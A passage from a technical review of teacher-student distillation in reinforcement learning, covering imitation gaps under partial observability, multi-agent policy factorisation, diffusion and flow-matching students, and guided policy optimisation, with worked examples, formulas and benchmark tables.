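Some of the teacher's extra knowledge can remain after averaging. Feng and colleagues show that the averaged teacher keeps an improvement if the teacher's changes to the student's probabilities raise the chance of success on average, assuming the student then continues as before. They tested this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model on three sets of competition mathematics problems. With an ordinary teacher that reads only the reference solution, the student averaged 42.8% correct. Also showing the teacher the student's attempt raised this to 43.4%, and training the teacher without showing it the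 attempt gave 42.9%. Doing both gave 48.4%. Training rewarded the teacher for correcting failed attempts and kept it close to the student. With a 4-billion-parameter model and a single run, the gain over the ordinary teacher was under one percentage point.

### When the history is enough

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, prove that copying can fall short even with unlimited data and a fairly informative sensor. Their example has two states, two signals and one decision. A parameter $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 describes how well the signals distinguish the states, and at $\gamma = 1$ they reveal the state completely. The correct action earns 1 in the first state and a smaller amount $\epsilon$ in the second. Whatever data the student learns from, and for any of the usual measures of distance between distributions,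 it loses at least

$$\frac{(1 - \epsilon)(1 - \gamma)}{4}$$

compared with the best policy that uses the same signals.

With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the first state has a probability of one third and always produces signal 1. The second state produces signal 1 half of the time and signal 2 otherwise. Signal 2 therefore identifies the second state, while signal 1, which occurs in two thirds of cases, leaves both states equally likely. After signal 1, the copying student guesses and earns 0.275 on average, while an agent that always bets on the first state earns 0.5. Averaged over both signals, the difference is 0.15, somewhat above the guaranteed minimum of about 0.11. The student earns less for the same reason as in the two-door game.

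The loss disappears at $\gamma = 1$, which led Cai and colleagues to the deterministic filter condition, under which copying the teacher works. It requires an agent's complete history to determine the current state at every step. This covers tasks with a known start and no randomness in how the state changes, however poor the observations are. It also covers tasks in which the last $k$ observations and actions identify the state, even if nobody knows $k$ in advance. Under this condition, reinforcement learning can find a good teacher for the global state, while a decoder is trained separately to work out the current state from the previous state, the last action and the new observation. The student runs the decoder and passes the result to the teacher's policy. If the decoder makes any mistake in at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of episodes, and each of $H$ steps gives a reward of at most 1,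 the student loses at most $H\epsilon$ compared with the teacher.

For both parts, the data and computation needed grow only polynomially with the size of the task. Without access to the global state in training, the data needed can grow exponentially with $k$. Cai and colleagues also ran distillation on eight groups of tiny random tasks that meet the condition. It earned the highest average reward in all eight, although some margins were very small.

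The condition is much stricter for teams. Each agent must be able to work out the global state from its own observations and whatever the agents share. Cai and colleagues prove that if the agents' observations are only required to determine the state when pooled, even finding an equilibrium is PSPACE-hard, and no efficient algorithm is known for such problems. Access to the simulator's state doesn't help, because the problem is just as hard for someone who already has a full description of the task. A fleet of robots whose cameras together cover a whole warehouse can therefore be a poor candidate for copying a teacher if each robot sees only its own aisle.

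### Nearly knowing the state

Real sensors rarely determine the state completely, but they may come close. Song and colleagues measure how close with the decodability error. Given everything an agent has observed and done by step $t$, some state is the most probable. The decodability error is the average probability that this best guess is wrong:

$$\varepsilon_t = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \max_s \Pr(s \mid h_t)\right]$$

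It is 0.5 for agent 2 in the two-door game and 0 under the deterministic filter condition. If the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1, a perfectly trained copy earns at most $2\sum_t \varepsilon_t$ less than its teacher.

How fast this sum grows depends on the task's dynamics. Suppose a sensor shows the true state with probability at least $1 - \delta$ and may show anything the rest of the time. If the state changes deterministically, each new reading helps correct earlier ones, so the error shrinks rapidly from step to step and the total stays proportional to $\delta$ however long the task lasts. Randomness adds new uncertainty at every step. In the extreme case, the state is drawn afresh each time and old readings are useless. If 1% of readings are then wrong, a student that has to take a different action in every state will act differently from its teacher at least once in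 about 63% of 100-step episodes.

That result concerns the distance to the teacher, which no other student could make smaller. It doesn't prove that training on reward would do better than copying. Song and colleagues looked for such an advantage in experiments with a simulated two-legged walker, dog and humanoid, each on its own. The teachers received the exact state, while the students received the last few camera images, which left out some of that information. When a network predicted the humanoid's state from the images, its error was only 0.006 for the angle of the left elbow but 0.82 for the angular velocity of the left ankle, on a scale where always predicting the average would give about 1.

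Without motor noise, DAgger performed best on all three bodies and took less time than reinforcement learning from images. Copying only the teacher's own runs was competitive for the walker but fell behind for the dog and the humanoid. The researchers then added random motor noise to every action, and as the noise increased, reinforcement learning overtook DAgger on the humanoid and the dog. Giving the students more images sometimes improved reinforcement learning but did not improve DAgger. These findings fit the theory, although the noise was artificial and none of the tasks required an agent to seek information, as TigerDoor does.

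The students in the experiments had to work with a noise level of 0.2, and the researchers trained teachers at levels from 0.1 to 0.5. Somewhat unexpectedly, some teachers trained with more noise produced better students than the teacher trained at 0.2, by a wide margin for the humanoid and a small one for the dog. A student doesn't need to know the state if the teacher would act the same way in every state the student might be in. Song and colleagues therefore define the action-prediction error as the average of $1 - \max_a \bar\mu(a \mid h)$, which can replace the decodability error in their bound. In their experiments, teachers with lower action-prediction error generally had better students.

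They suggest that noise might reduce this error by making the teacher choose similar actions in similar states. Suppose any step length between 40 and 60 centimetres keeps a robot upright. A teacher trained without noise may choose 41 in one state and 59 in a very similar one. With noise, both choices risk a fall, so the teacher moves towards 50 in both states, and a student that can't tell the states apart loses little. Too much noise can reverse the benefit, because some states may then have no safe action. When the students' own task had no motor noise, the best teacher to copy was the one trained without noise.

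For the imitation gap to be zero, *RAIL* (2026) requires that the teacher's action, given the student's observation, not depend on anything else the teacher sees. Engineers have a reason to violate this condition. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that a teacher with more information learns faster and performs better, but it can also rely on facts that its student can't infer.

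### When the average is not a valid action

When a student chooses from a short list of actions, averaging the teacher's behaviour over states the student can't tell apart makes it guess, but each guess is still an action the teacher might have taken. With continuous movements, the average can be an action the teacher would take in none of those states. If the teacher steers hard left around an obstacle in one state and hard right in another, a student trained with squared error drives straight into it.

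Tao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *CoDiMAD*, analyse this problem for teams of robots that cannot communicate. Suppose the teacher's movements for one observation form two clusters, with centres a distance $\Delta$ apart and spread $\sigma$ around each centre. The first cluster has weight $w$ and the second $1 - w$. The squared-error student outputs the weighted mean of the two centres, which lies at a distance of $m\Delta$ from the nearer one, where $m$ is the smaller of $w$ and $1 - w$. The density of the teacher's movements at that point is at most

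$$\exp\left(-\frac{m^2 \Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

times the peak density of a single cluster. For two equally common clusters centred at $-1$ and $+1$ with a spread of 0.25, this factor is $e^{-8}$, or about 0.0003. The student has settled on a movement that its teacher almost never makes.

CoDiMAD replaces the single output with a diffusion model. Training has three stages:

1. MAPPO trains a teacher that reads maps of the whole arena, with the positions of all robots and targets.
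2. The finished teacher controls the team, and the researchers record each robot's local observations together with the teacher's movements. They keep only successful episodes without collisions.
3. A diffusion student learns to generate the recorded movements from the local observations and a memory of earlier ones. All the robots run the same student network.

An ideally trained diffusion student reproduces the full distribution of the teacher's movements for a given history. This distribution is the continuous counterpart of $\bar\mu$, so the student still learns an average, but of probabilities rather than movements.

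Tao and colleagues simulated teams of three robots in three tasks. In coverage, the robots explore an arena with obstacles. In pursuit, they try to catch a target that can move twice as fast as them. In box pushing, they move a heavy box to a goal. The arena is 200 units wide, and each robot can sense up to 60 units away. The table gives averages over three random seeds with 200 episodes each. "Regression student" means a student with the same kind of memory that learns by minimising squared error. The collision figures are detections per episode.

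| Policy | Area covered (%) | Collisions | Targets caught (%) | Collisions | Boxes delivered (%) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher with global view | 97.6 | 0.42 | 99.1 | 0.83 | 98.2 | 1.18 |
| MAPPO with local view, no teacher | 83.7 | 0.71 | 14.2 | 1.89 | 18.0 | 1.17 |
| Regression student | 80.9 | 10.37 | 90.3 | 3.41 | 6.5 | 10.32 |
| Diffusion student without memory | 94.8 | 0.81 | 84.0 | 1.41 | 68.9 | 2.39 |
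| Diffusion student | 95.7 | 0.55 | 90.6 | 0.80 | 72.2 | 2.37 |

In box pushing, training students to copy an almost flawless teacher with a squared-error loss produced a worse team than training without a teacher. The diffusion student learned from the same recordings and delivered eleven times as many boxes as the squared-error student. It kept 68% of the teacher's advantage over local training in this task, 86% in coverage and 90% in pursuit.

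Averaging is a plausible explanation for the regression student's failures, but there is little direct evidence for it. Tao and colleagues picked one observation for which the teacher's movements formed two clusters. The diffusion student's samples covered both, and the regression student's output fell between them. That observation comes from pursuit, the one task in which the two students succeeded equally often. They did not count how often such clusters occur in box pushing. Randomness itself may also have helped the diffusion student, since a deterministic robot stuck against a wall can keep repeating the same useless movement. A regression student with added noise or a simpler model that can represent two clusters would have tested this.

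The diffusion student takes about 17 milliseconds per decision, compared with 1.3 for the regression student, but that is still fast enough for many robots. It also worked in larger teams without retraining. With nine robots, it covered 99.6% of the arena and caught every target, though the extra robots make both tasks easier. Collisions rose to 4.6 per episode in the coverage task and 6.9 in the target-catching task. All these results come from simulations with identical robots and simplified motion.

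### What sampling and memory can recover

A diffusion student avoids movements that make no sense in any state, but it doesn't identify which state it is in. Whether this matters depends on why the teacher's answers differ. For example, a robot may have to get around an obstacle. In one version of the task, both sides are open, and the teacher chooses a side based on a distant detail that doesn't affect success. In the other, one side is blocked further along, where the robot can't see it, and each side is blocked equally often.

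| Student's behaviour | Both sides open | One side blocked, out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the average movement | hits the obstacle | hits the obstacle |
| Samples one of the teacher's movements | always gets past | gets past half the time |
| Looks around the corner first | always gets past, but later | always gets past, but later |

Sampling solves the first version completely, but in the second the robot still has to guess which side is open. The teacher already knows, so it never looks around the corner, and the student can't learn to look by copying the teacher's movements, whatever method it uses. Tao and colleagues attribute the diffusion student's remaining failures in box pushing to the precise timing and angles that the task requires. Missing information could also be a cause, as could robots separately sampling movements from incompatible plans.

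Memory also helps, because it can rule out some of the states consistent with a single observation. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) considers the limiting case, in which the history contains everything about the hidden information that the teacher uses. The imitation gap then disappears, leaving only ordinary copying errors, and the student's loss grows at most in proportion to $T^2\epsilon$. Ross and colleagues derived the same rate for a student that sees everything its teacher sees.

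In CoDiMAD, giving the students memory raised the capture rate from 84.0% to 90.6% in pursuit, where a target or teammate may have just moved out of range. Memory added 3.3 points in box pushing and only 0.9 in coverage. The students without memory also received their own current velocity, which may explain part of these small differences. A robot already moving left around an obstacle can use its velocity to stick with that plan instead of switching sides at every step.

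Memory can only store what the agent has observed, which depends on how it acts. The agent on the line can remember that an end is empty only after it has walked there. A TigerDoor student with perfect memory still earns 0.5, because it has nothing to remember when it makes its first decision.

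## When the teacher's joint policy cannot be split among the agents

Some teacher policies cannot be copied by separate students even when every student sees the complete global state, because each agent still doesn't know what its teammates are about to do. If the teacher chooses the agents' actions randomly but in a correlated way, students that act independently cannot reproduce the correlation. Li and colleagues, in their paper on multi-agent guided policy optimisation, treat this as a second problem besides missing observations, one that arises only with multiple agents.

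### Copies that fail half the time

In one example, three agents each name an integer and succeed only if the numbers add up to 10. An autoregressive teacher could always succeed by having agent 1 name 3 or 4 with equal probability, agent 2 always name 3, and agent 3 name whatever number completes the sum.

Now each student copies its own part perfectly. Agent 1's student names 3 or 4 at random. So does agent 3's student, because the teacher gave agent 3 each number in half of the games. But the two students draw their numbers separately:

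| Numbers named | Total | Teacher | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 4 | 10 | 50% | 25% |
| 4, 3, 3 | 10 | 50% | 25% |
| 3, 3, 3 | 9 | never | 25% |
| 4, 3, 4 | 11 | never | 25% |

The students succeed half the time. Better sensors would not help, since every agent already knows the target and there is nothing else to observe. Agent 3 needs to know the result of agent 1's draw, but it cannot, because both agents act at the same time.

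If the teacher has $m$ equally likely plans and two agents must pick matching parts, their copies succeed with probability $1/m$. If $n$ agents must all match, the probability is $1/m^{n-1}$, so the eight agents in the earlier left-or-right example agreed only once in 128 attempts. Copies match more often when one plan is much more likely than the others. If the teacher uses one of two plans 90% of the time, two copies match in $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of cases.

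In tasks longer than the one-step sum game, a mismatch may be temporary. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and the teacher randomly sends both to their left or both to their right. After one step, each robot can see which way the other moved. If their moves happened to match, they can tell from the state which plan they are following and continue with it. If not, they are in a situation that never occurs in the teacher's own runs, and they need the kind of training data that DAgger collects.

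### The closest separate policies

Ye, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Global Optimality in Cooperative MARL with the Transformation And Distillation Framework*, split the KL divergence between a joint teacher and a team of separate students into one term per agent and a constant. With full observability, it reads

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\mu \,\Big\|\, \prod_i \pi_i\Big) = -\sum_i \sum_{a_i} \mu_i(a_i \mid s) \log \pi_i(a_i \mid s) \;-\; H(\mu)$$

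Here $\mu_i(a_i \mid s)$ is the teacher's marginal for agent $i$, or how often it gives that agent the action $a_i$ in state $s$, whatever the others do. The entropy $H$ measures randomness, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Each agent's term is smallest when $\pi_i = \mu_i$, so the closest factored policy is the product of the marginals. In the sum game, this is the policy that fails half the time.

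The divergence that remains is the total correlation of the teacher's actions:

$$\sum_i H(\mu_i) - H(\mu)$$

For the sum game, it is $1 + 0 + 1 - 1 = 1$ bit. When two agents must match on one of $m$ equally likely plans, it is $\log_2 m$ bits. It is zero only if the teacher chooses each agent's action independently.

This loss is easy to miss during training. If each student learns from its agent's marginal, every student's training loss can fall to zero while the team still fails in half of its games. If the students learn from an autoregressive teacher's probabilities given the earlier actions, their total training loss stops falling at 1 bit, all of it from agent 3's student. That student seems to be learning slowly, but it cannot do any better.

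Partial views add a separate loss on top:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\mu \,\Big\|\, \prod_i \pi_i\Big)\Big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i H(\mu_i) - H(\mu)\Big]}_{\text{from splitting the policy}} + \underbrace{\sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu_i(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_i(\cdot \mid h_i))\big]}_{\text{from what each agent cannot see or has not learned}}$$

Better sensors or a longer memory can reduce only the second term.

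If the students come first in the divergence, it is infinite whenever they can produce a total that the teacher never produces. Independent agents can avoid totals of 9 and 11 only by not randomising, so the best students always play 4, 3, 3 or always play 3, 3, 4. Their divergence from the teacher is again 1 bit, but they now succeed every time. Reversing the order helps here because the students can settle on one plan during training. It did not help agent 2 in the two-door game, because no fixed choice matched the teacher in both states.

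This remedy has limits. The students have to train together, or they may settle on different plans. The divergence also doesn't account for reward, so if the teacher uses two plans, the students may settle on the worse one. The teacher also has to be fairly reliable. If its mistakes are split evenly between totals of 9 and 11 and occur in less than about 12% of games, random play is an unstable equilibrium, and any small difference between the students' probabilities pushes them towards one plan. If mistakes are more frequent, random play is the best fit in this order too.

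### Why the team doesn't need the random choice

A cooperative team can always reach its best possible reward without correlating its agents' random choices. When a teacher picks at random among several deterministic plans, its expected reward is the weighted average of the plans' expected rewards. At least one plan matches or exceeds that average, so the team can use that plan every time. With full observability, each agent can then carry out its own part of the plan.

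The argument also covers partial views. Suppose the agents share a random signal $h$, such as a coin toss they can all see, and each acts on its own history and $h$. If $\pi^h$ is the factored policy they follow for a given signal, then

$$J = \sum_h \Pr(h)\, J(\pi^h) \le \max_h J(\pi^h)$$

The agents can agree in advance to act as if the best signal always came up. A shared signal therefore never raises the reward of the best decentralised policy. (Games against an opponent who adapts are different, because a predictable team can be easier to beat.)

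All of the students' shortfall in the sum game is therefore avoidable, because it depends on which optimal policy the teacher happens to have. As Li and colleagues point out, a teacher that always plays 4, 3, 3 gets the same reward, and its policy can be split perfectly among the students. But training on reward alone doesn't favour this policy, and many reinforcement learning algorithms even favour mixed policies. They add a small bonus for random behaviour to encourage exploration, so a teacher with two equally good plans gets a larger bonus by mixing them.

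### Why separate policies are hard to learn directly

Even if the best policy splits this easily, engineers who skip the joint teacher and train separate policies from the start may not find it. Ye and colleagues prove that gradient-based training of separate policies can get stuck on a worse solution. Penalties for mismatched actions can discourage the agents from trying a better plan, as in the earlier game with the loss of 100. Ye and colleagues prove a similar result for value decomposition, the family of methods that includes QMIX.

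Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, measured how much this can hurt performance. They simulated a system of four components that wear out, with one agent per component deciding at each step whether to inspect it, repair it or do nothing. The system works as long as at least a set number of components work. The system is small enough for a planner to find a nearly optimal central policy, which most studies of teams cannot do.

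Two of the learners, a joint DQN and a joint actor-critic, choose among all 81 joint actions. A third, DCMAC, gives every agent information about all four components but lets each choose its own action. The table shows, in percent, how much more each method's best run out of ten cost than the planner's policy. The last column averages DCMAC and six other methods whose agents also choose separately but act on local information.

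| Components that must work | Joint DQN | Joint actor-critic | DCMAC | Average of separate choosers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 of 4 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 2 of 4 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 6.8 | 10.3 |

The agents have little to coordinate when every component must work, because each should maintain its own. But if one working component is enough, they have to divide the work. The planner then maintains components 1 and 2 and lets the other two fail, whereas DCMAC's best run maintained only component 2. Separate policies with full information could represent the planner's solution, so DCMAC's extra cost comes from failing to learn it. One method whose agents saw only their own components came within 6.3% of the planner, so lack of information was not the main obstacle either.

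These agents learned from reward, without a teacher, so the study does not measure the loss from copying one. Bhustali and colleagues also note that their figures include ordinary learning errors, and some runs of the joint actor-critic got stuck on one component as well. In the two middle rows, the joint learners had little or no advantage. The clearest evidence for a coordination problem is the last row and a one-step game in which the joint learners always found the best reward of 11, while DCMAC always reached only 7.

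### Learn jointly, then break the ties

Transformation and distillation, the framework that Ye and colleagues propose, uses a joint policy for learning and removes its randomness before splitting it:

1. The transformation turns the team into one imaginary agent that chooses the team's actions one at a time. After each choice, it moves to an imaginary state that records the real state and the choices so far. The reward arrives after the last choice. To keep the timing right, each of the $n$ choices uses the discount factor $\gamma^{1/n}$.
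2. Any single-agent algorithm learns a policy for this imaginary agent.
3. For every state and every list of earlier choices, the policy keeps only its most probable action. If several are tied, it keeps any one of them.
4. Each agent receives the resulting rule. Since it sees the full state, it can work out the choices of the agents before it and then make its own.

In the sum game, step 3 permanently breaks the tie between 3 and 4. If agent 1 gets 4, agent 3's rule becomes "name 3", and the team always succeeds without communicating.

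Ye and colleagues prove that in any fully observed task with finitely many states and actions, the separate agents are optimal if the single-agent algorithm is guaranteed to find an optimal policy. This holds because an optimal policy gives probability only to optimal actions, so it doesn't matter which one is kept. The proof doesn't cover a teacher that falls short of optimal. If such a teacher makes a losing first move in 51% of games and a winning one in 49%, step 3 turns it into a team that always loses.

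The guarantee doesn't extend to partial views, because an agent can no longer work out what the others will do. For those tasks, Ye and colleagues built TAD-PPO, which trains students to copy the joint policy by minimising the KL divergence with the teacher's policy as the first argument. In principle, this brings back the problem of the sum game, but the students performed about as well as their teacher on StarCraft II battles and football exercises, averaged over three runs. A likely reason is that the teachers had settled on one plan by the end of training, which leaves almost no total correlation to lose, though Ye and colleagues did not measure this.

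Joint training helped most where separate learners get stuck. In a StarCraft battle that Ye and colleagues designed, three units face an enemy that explodes and a weaker one that stands closer. They can prevent the explosion only if all three fire at the more distant enemy. A single unit that switches target gains nothing and slows the attack on the nearer one. MAPPO never learned to have all three switch, while TAD-PPO did after about 4 million steps.

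### When the plans come from recordings

A teacher that learns from recorded games has less freedom to settle on one plan, because its task is to reproduce whatever mixture the recordings contain. MAC-Flow, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, is one such system. Lee, Lee and Zhang (2025), in *Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching*, train a joint flow-matching teacher that turns a list of random numbers $z = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$ into a joint action in ten passes through a network. Each student then learns to produce its part in a single pass from its own observation $o_i$ and its own share of the noise, $z_i$. The students minimise

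$$\mathbb{E}\left[-Q(\mathbf{o}, \mathbf{a}) + \alpha \sum_i \big\lVert \pi_i(o_i, z_i) - \mu(\mathbf{o}, z)_i \big\rVert^2\right]$$

The squared distance trains each student to copy the teacher, and $Q$, a learned estimate of the team's reward, moves the students towards better actions. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two. On StarCraft tasks, the students choose their actions about 14.5 times faster than diffusion-based methods do.

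Lee and colleagues prove that the students' estimated reward differs from the teacher's by at most a constant times the square root of the average squared distance. This bound is useful only if the distance can become small. The distance could reach zero only if each agent's part of the teacher's output depended only on that agent's own observation and noise, which would make the agents' choices independent in a given situation.

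Lee and colleagues test the opposite case in a task named XOR, after the logical operation "exclusive or". Two agents each pick a number, and the good pairs are $(-1, +1)$ and $(+1, -1)$. The teacher reproduces both pairs accurately, but the students' outputs collapse towards the middle of the range, where neither pair lies. They conclude that the coordination in this task is fundamentally inseparable. The mixture of the two pairs is inseparable, but either pair on its own can be split between the agents, and a team that always played $(-1, +1)$ would earn the full reward.

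The reward estimate can't push the students towards one pair here. MAC-Flow averages separate values for the agents, so if agent 2 is equally likely to pick either number, both of agent 1's options look equally good. The same estimate works well in another small game, where each agent picks 0 or 1 and the team earns the sum. The recordings consist mostly of pairs worth 1, and the teacher reproduces them, but the students shift towards $(1, 1)$, which is worth 2. This game is an easy test for the method because an average of separate values fits it exactly.

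### Teachers that choose in a way students can't copy

Part of MAC-Flow's trouble starts with the teacher. Ordinary flow matching pairs each noise sample with a random recorded action, so training pulls neighbouring samples towards different plans, and some of the teacher's outputs end up between plans. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2026) introduced MoSDOT to correct this. For each situation, MoSDOT groups the recorded joint actions into plans and counts how often each occurs. It then divides the space of noise samples into one region per plan, with sizes that match those frequencies, and tries to minimise the average squared distance between each sample and its plan. The teacher learns to send every sample in a region to the same plan.

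A test with landmarks shows why a teacher's use of noise matters. Each of three agents can head for either of its two landmarks, so all eight combinations are valid and separate students could reproduce them exactly. Sangmin Lee and colleagues compared four generative teachers, each trained with a different method: ordinary flow matching, MoSDOT, IMLE or Drifting. For each teacher, they kept one agent's noise fixed, changed its teammates' noise and counted how often the agent switched landmarks. The table gives percentages over four runs, and "success" means that an agent reaches one of its landmarks.

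| Teacher | Agent switches when only teammates' noise changes | Teacher's success | Students' success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | 0.0 | 91.5 | 84.6 |
| IMLE | 12.9 | 84.8 | 55.8 |
| Drifting | 30.7 | 98.5 | 68.5 |
| MoSDOT | 0.2 | 99.1 | 97.1 |

The Drifting teacher almost always reaches a landmark, but an agent's choice often depends on random numbers that its student never receives. A student trained with squared error averages over these numbers and heads between the landmarks. The share of samples in which all three agents set off in a valid direction fell from 86.3% for the teacher to 1.0% for the students with Drifting, from 97.3% to 47.1% with IMLE, and only from 95.0% to 91.7% with MoSDOT. A teacher's success rate is therefore a poor guide to how well students can copy it, even when a perfect copy exists.

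In the XOR task, independent agents cannot copy the teacher perfectly. Lee and colleagues calculate that students who reproduce the teacher's marginals produce a good pair half the time. If the teacher also outputs the useless pair $(0, 0)$ with probability $q$, their success rate drops to $(1 - q)^2/2$, or 32% for $q = 0.2$. Removing that pair from the teacher's output only brings the rate back to 50%. Even 50% is optimistic for students trained with squared error, because MoSDOT's two regions for this task are divided by which agent's random number is larger, and a student that knows only its own number will usually output something between $-1$ and $+1$.

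### A shared random signal

Lee and colleagues close the remaining gap by giving all agents the same random signal while they act. In XOR, one bit is enough. When it is 0, agent 1 plays $-1$ and agent 2 plays $+1$, and when it is 1, they swap. The agents exchange no observations or messages, and their joint behaviour matches the recordings exactly. For $K$ plans, $\lceil \log_2 K \rceil$ bits are enough if the agents can act independently once they know the plan. The agents can generate the signal from a common seed, but they need to stay synchronised. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a shared signal won't be possible in some applications.

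The signal preserves the variety of the recordings, which may be the aim if the team has to imitate human players. The signal isn't necessary for reward, since agents that always act as if the bit were 0 do equally well in XOR.

The benchmark results are for MoSDOT without the shared signal. The table gives average scores over six runs. DoF is a diffusion method that splits the generation process among the agents, and SMACv2 is a version of the StarCraft benchmark with random starting positions and unit types.

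| Benchmark | DoF | MAC-Flow | MoSDOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft battles (SMACv1, 15 datasets) | 15.6 | 15.6 | 16.7 |
| Randomised StarCraft battles (SMACv2, 3 datasets) | 14.0 | 13.1 | 11.9 |
| Spreading out over landmarks (4 datasets) | — | 65.8 | 82.6 |

MoSDOT's gains are uneven. Over a third of its lead over MAC-Flow on SMACv1 comes from one dataset of poor play with three marines, where results varied widely between runs. Two thirds of its lead in the landmark task comes from recordings of random behaviour.

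Nearly all of MoSDOT's deficit to MAC-Flow on SMACv2 comes from battles between teams of ten, where it scored 9.4 against 13.0. Lee and colleagues suggest that the recordings of these battles contain too few repeated joint actions to form meaningful plans. MoSDOT found 88,729 separate plans in 200,000 recorded steps, or about one for every two steps. But in one of the five-against-five battles, it found only 2,380 plans in the same number of steps and still did no better than MAC-Flow, so a lack of repetition can't be the only thing limiting it.

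## Training the teacher to stay within the students' reach

A student can't copy an action that depends on something it never sees, or one that has to match a teammate's random choice. Most of the teachers described so far learn without regard to these limits. There are partial exceptions: DDCA's teacher values actions partly by what the student would do next, and some experts trained with motor noise were easier to copy. Guided policy optimisation, which Li and colleagues published in May 2025, builds the restriction into every round of training. The teacher may improve on the student's current policy, but it must then return to a policy the student can reproduce.

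### Four steps, repeated

The method trains one teacher and one student together:

1. The teacher, which sees the global state, acts and collects experience.
2. The teacher improves its policy by reinforcement learning on that experience.
3. The student learns to copy the improved teacher.
4. The teacher is reset to the student's policy, so it again acts the same way in any two states that the student can't tell apart.

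The theory assumes a particular kind of update in step 2, called policy mirror descent. It raises the expected reward while a KL divergence holds the new policy close to the old one. Write $Q_k(s, a)$ for the reward expected after action $a$ if the current policy $\mu_k$ continues from there. The improved teacher is then

$$\hat\mu_k(a \mid s) \propto \mu_k(a \mid s)\, \exp\big(\eta\, Q_k(s, a)\big)$$

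where the step size $\eta$ controls how far the policy may move.

Li and colleagues prove that if the teacher can represent any policy and all four steps are exact, the student's policy changes just as if it had taken a mirror descent step on the reward, restricted to the policies it can represent. The student is therefore trained towards higher reward even though its own loss contains no reward and it never acts.

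Li and colleagues use reward to train only the teacher, which sees everything, and give the student the easier task of copying it. They argue that reward-based updates are noisy, especially for an agent with a partial view.

### One pass through TigerDoor-alt

The two-door game is based on TigerDoor-alt, a single-agent puzzle with the same prizes of 2 on the left and 1 on the right. A student that copies a fully trained teacher earns 0.75, while one that always goes left earns 1.0.

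Suppose teacher and student both start by choosing at random, and the step size is 0.4. One pass then goes as follows:

- When the prize is on the left, the update multiplies the teacher's weight on left by $e^{0.8}$, so the teacher now goes left 69% of the time.
- When the prize is on the right, it multiplies the weight on right by only $e^{0.4}$, because that prize is smaller. The teacher goes right 60% of the time and left 40%.
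- The student can't tell the two cases apart, so it learns the average and goes left 55% of the time.
- The reset makes the teacher go left 55% of the time in both cases.

Three more passes bring the student to 59%, 62% and 66%. In general, if the teacher's probability of going left rises by $p$ in the first case and falls by $q$ in the second, the student's rises by $(p - q)/2$. A fully trained teacher has $p = q$ because it always finds the prize, whatever the prize is worth. A teacher that has taken only a small step still reflects the difference in value, and the student picks it up. (The appendix of the paper gives both shifts a plus sign, but the argument needs a minus for the second.)

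The step does have to be small. The same calculation, repeated until the student stops changing, gives:

| Step size $\eta$ | Student finally goes left | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.48 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 89% | 0.95 |
| 1 | 71% | 0.86 |
| 2 | 57% | 0.78 |
| no limit | 50% | 0.75 |

With large steps, the loop reduces to ordinary copying. The results in the table are for a copying loss with the teacher first in the KL divergence, as in the single-agent implementation. The proof uses the reverse order, in which the student averages the log probabilities and reaches 100% with any step size.

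The student also learns to solve the original TigerDoor problem, in which the agent can listen for a penalty of 0.1, for a similar reason. In each state the teacher's update favours the correct door most, but the student can't copy this because the correct door differs between the states. Listening is a good choice in both, so averaging across the states preserves its probability. Copying action values from an ordinary teacher could also lead a student to wait forever. The reset prevents this by basing the value of waiting on what the student would do next.

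In experiments on both problems, every version of guided policy optimisation found the student's optimum, including one that trained the student by copying alone.

### A limit instead of a full reset

In the practical versions, Li and colleagues limit how far the teacher can get ahead of the students rather than resetting it completely. A student may lag behind because it can't see enough, but it may also just need more training, and a full reset would then throw away useful progress. A teacher that is slightly ahead also collects better experience.

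GPO-penalty adds the KL divergence between teacher and student to the teacher's loss. The weight on this term rises when the divergence exceeds a threshold and falls when the divergence is well below it. The same weight scales an extra loss that trains the student on reward, so a student that can't keep up with the teacher learns more from reward. This extra training uses the teacher's experience, which is valid for the student only while the two act alike. GPO-clip uses a fixed band around the student's probabilities, which is described below for teams.

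Li and colleagues tested both on 28 versions of simulated robot tasks. The students received no velocities, and most versions added noise to their other readings. GPO-clip generally did best, followed by GPO-penalty, then PPO (proximal policy optimisation, the single-agent algorithm behind MAPPO) with a critic that had full information, and then the version that trained the student by copying alone. So without reward-based training of the student, even a teacher held close to the student was less useful than a good critic. Copying such a teacher still worked better than copying one that trained alongside the student without any limit.

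By contrast, in 15 memory tasks, such as recalling cards, the student could in principle work out everything the teacher knew. Li and colleagues switched off the student's reward-based training in nearly all of these tasks, and both versions still usually beat PPO. They did worse than PPO in one hard counting task, where the student's network did not retain enough information and a loose limit let the teacher move out of the student's reach. The method runs about 10% to 20% slower than PPO with a privileged critic.

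### MAGPO's two loss functions

Multi-agent guided policy optimisation (MAGPO), presented at ICLR 2026, applies the loop to teams. Its autoregressive teacher chooses agent $i$'s action based on the global view $s$ and the actions of earlier agents, $a_{<i}$. In principle, the teacher can always be fully reset, because it can reproduce any factored policy by ignoring those earlier actions.

The teacher's loss starts from PPO. Let $\rho_i$ be the teacher's new probability for the action it took, divided by its old one, and let $A$ be the estimated advantage of what happened. Li and colleagues minimise

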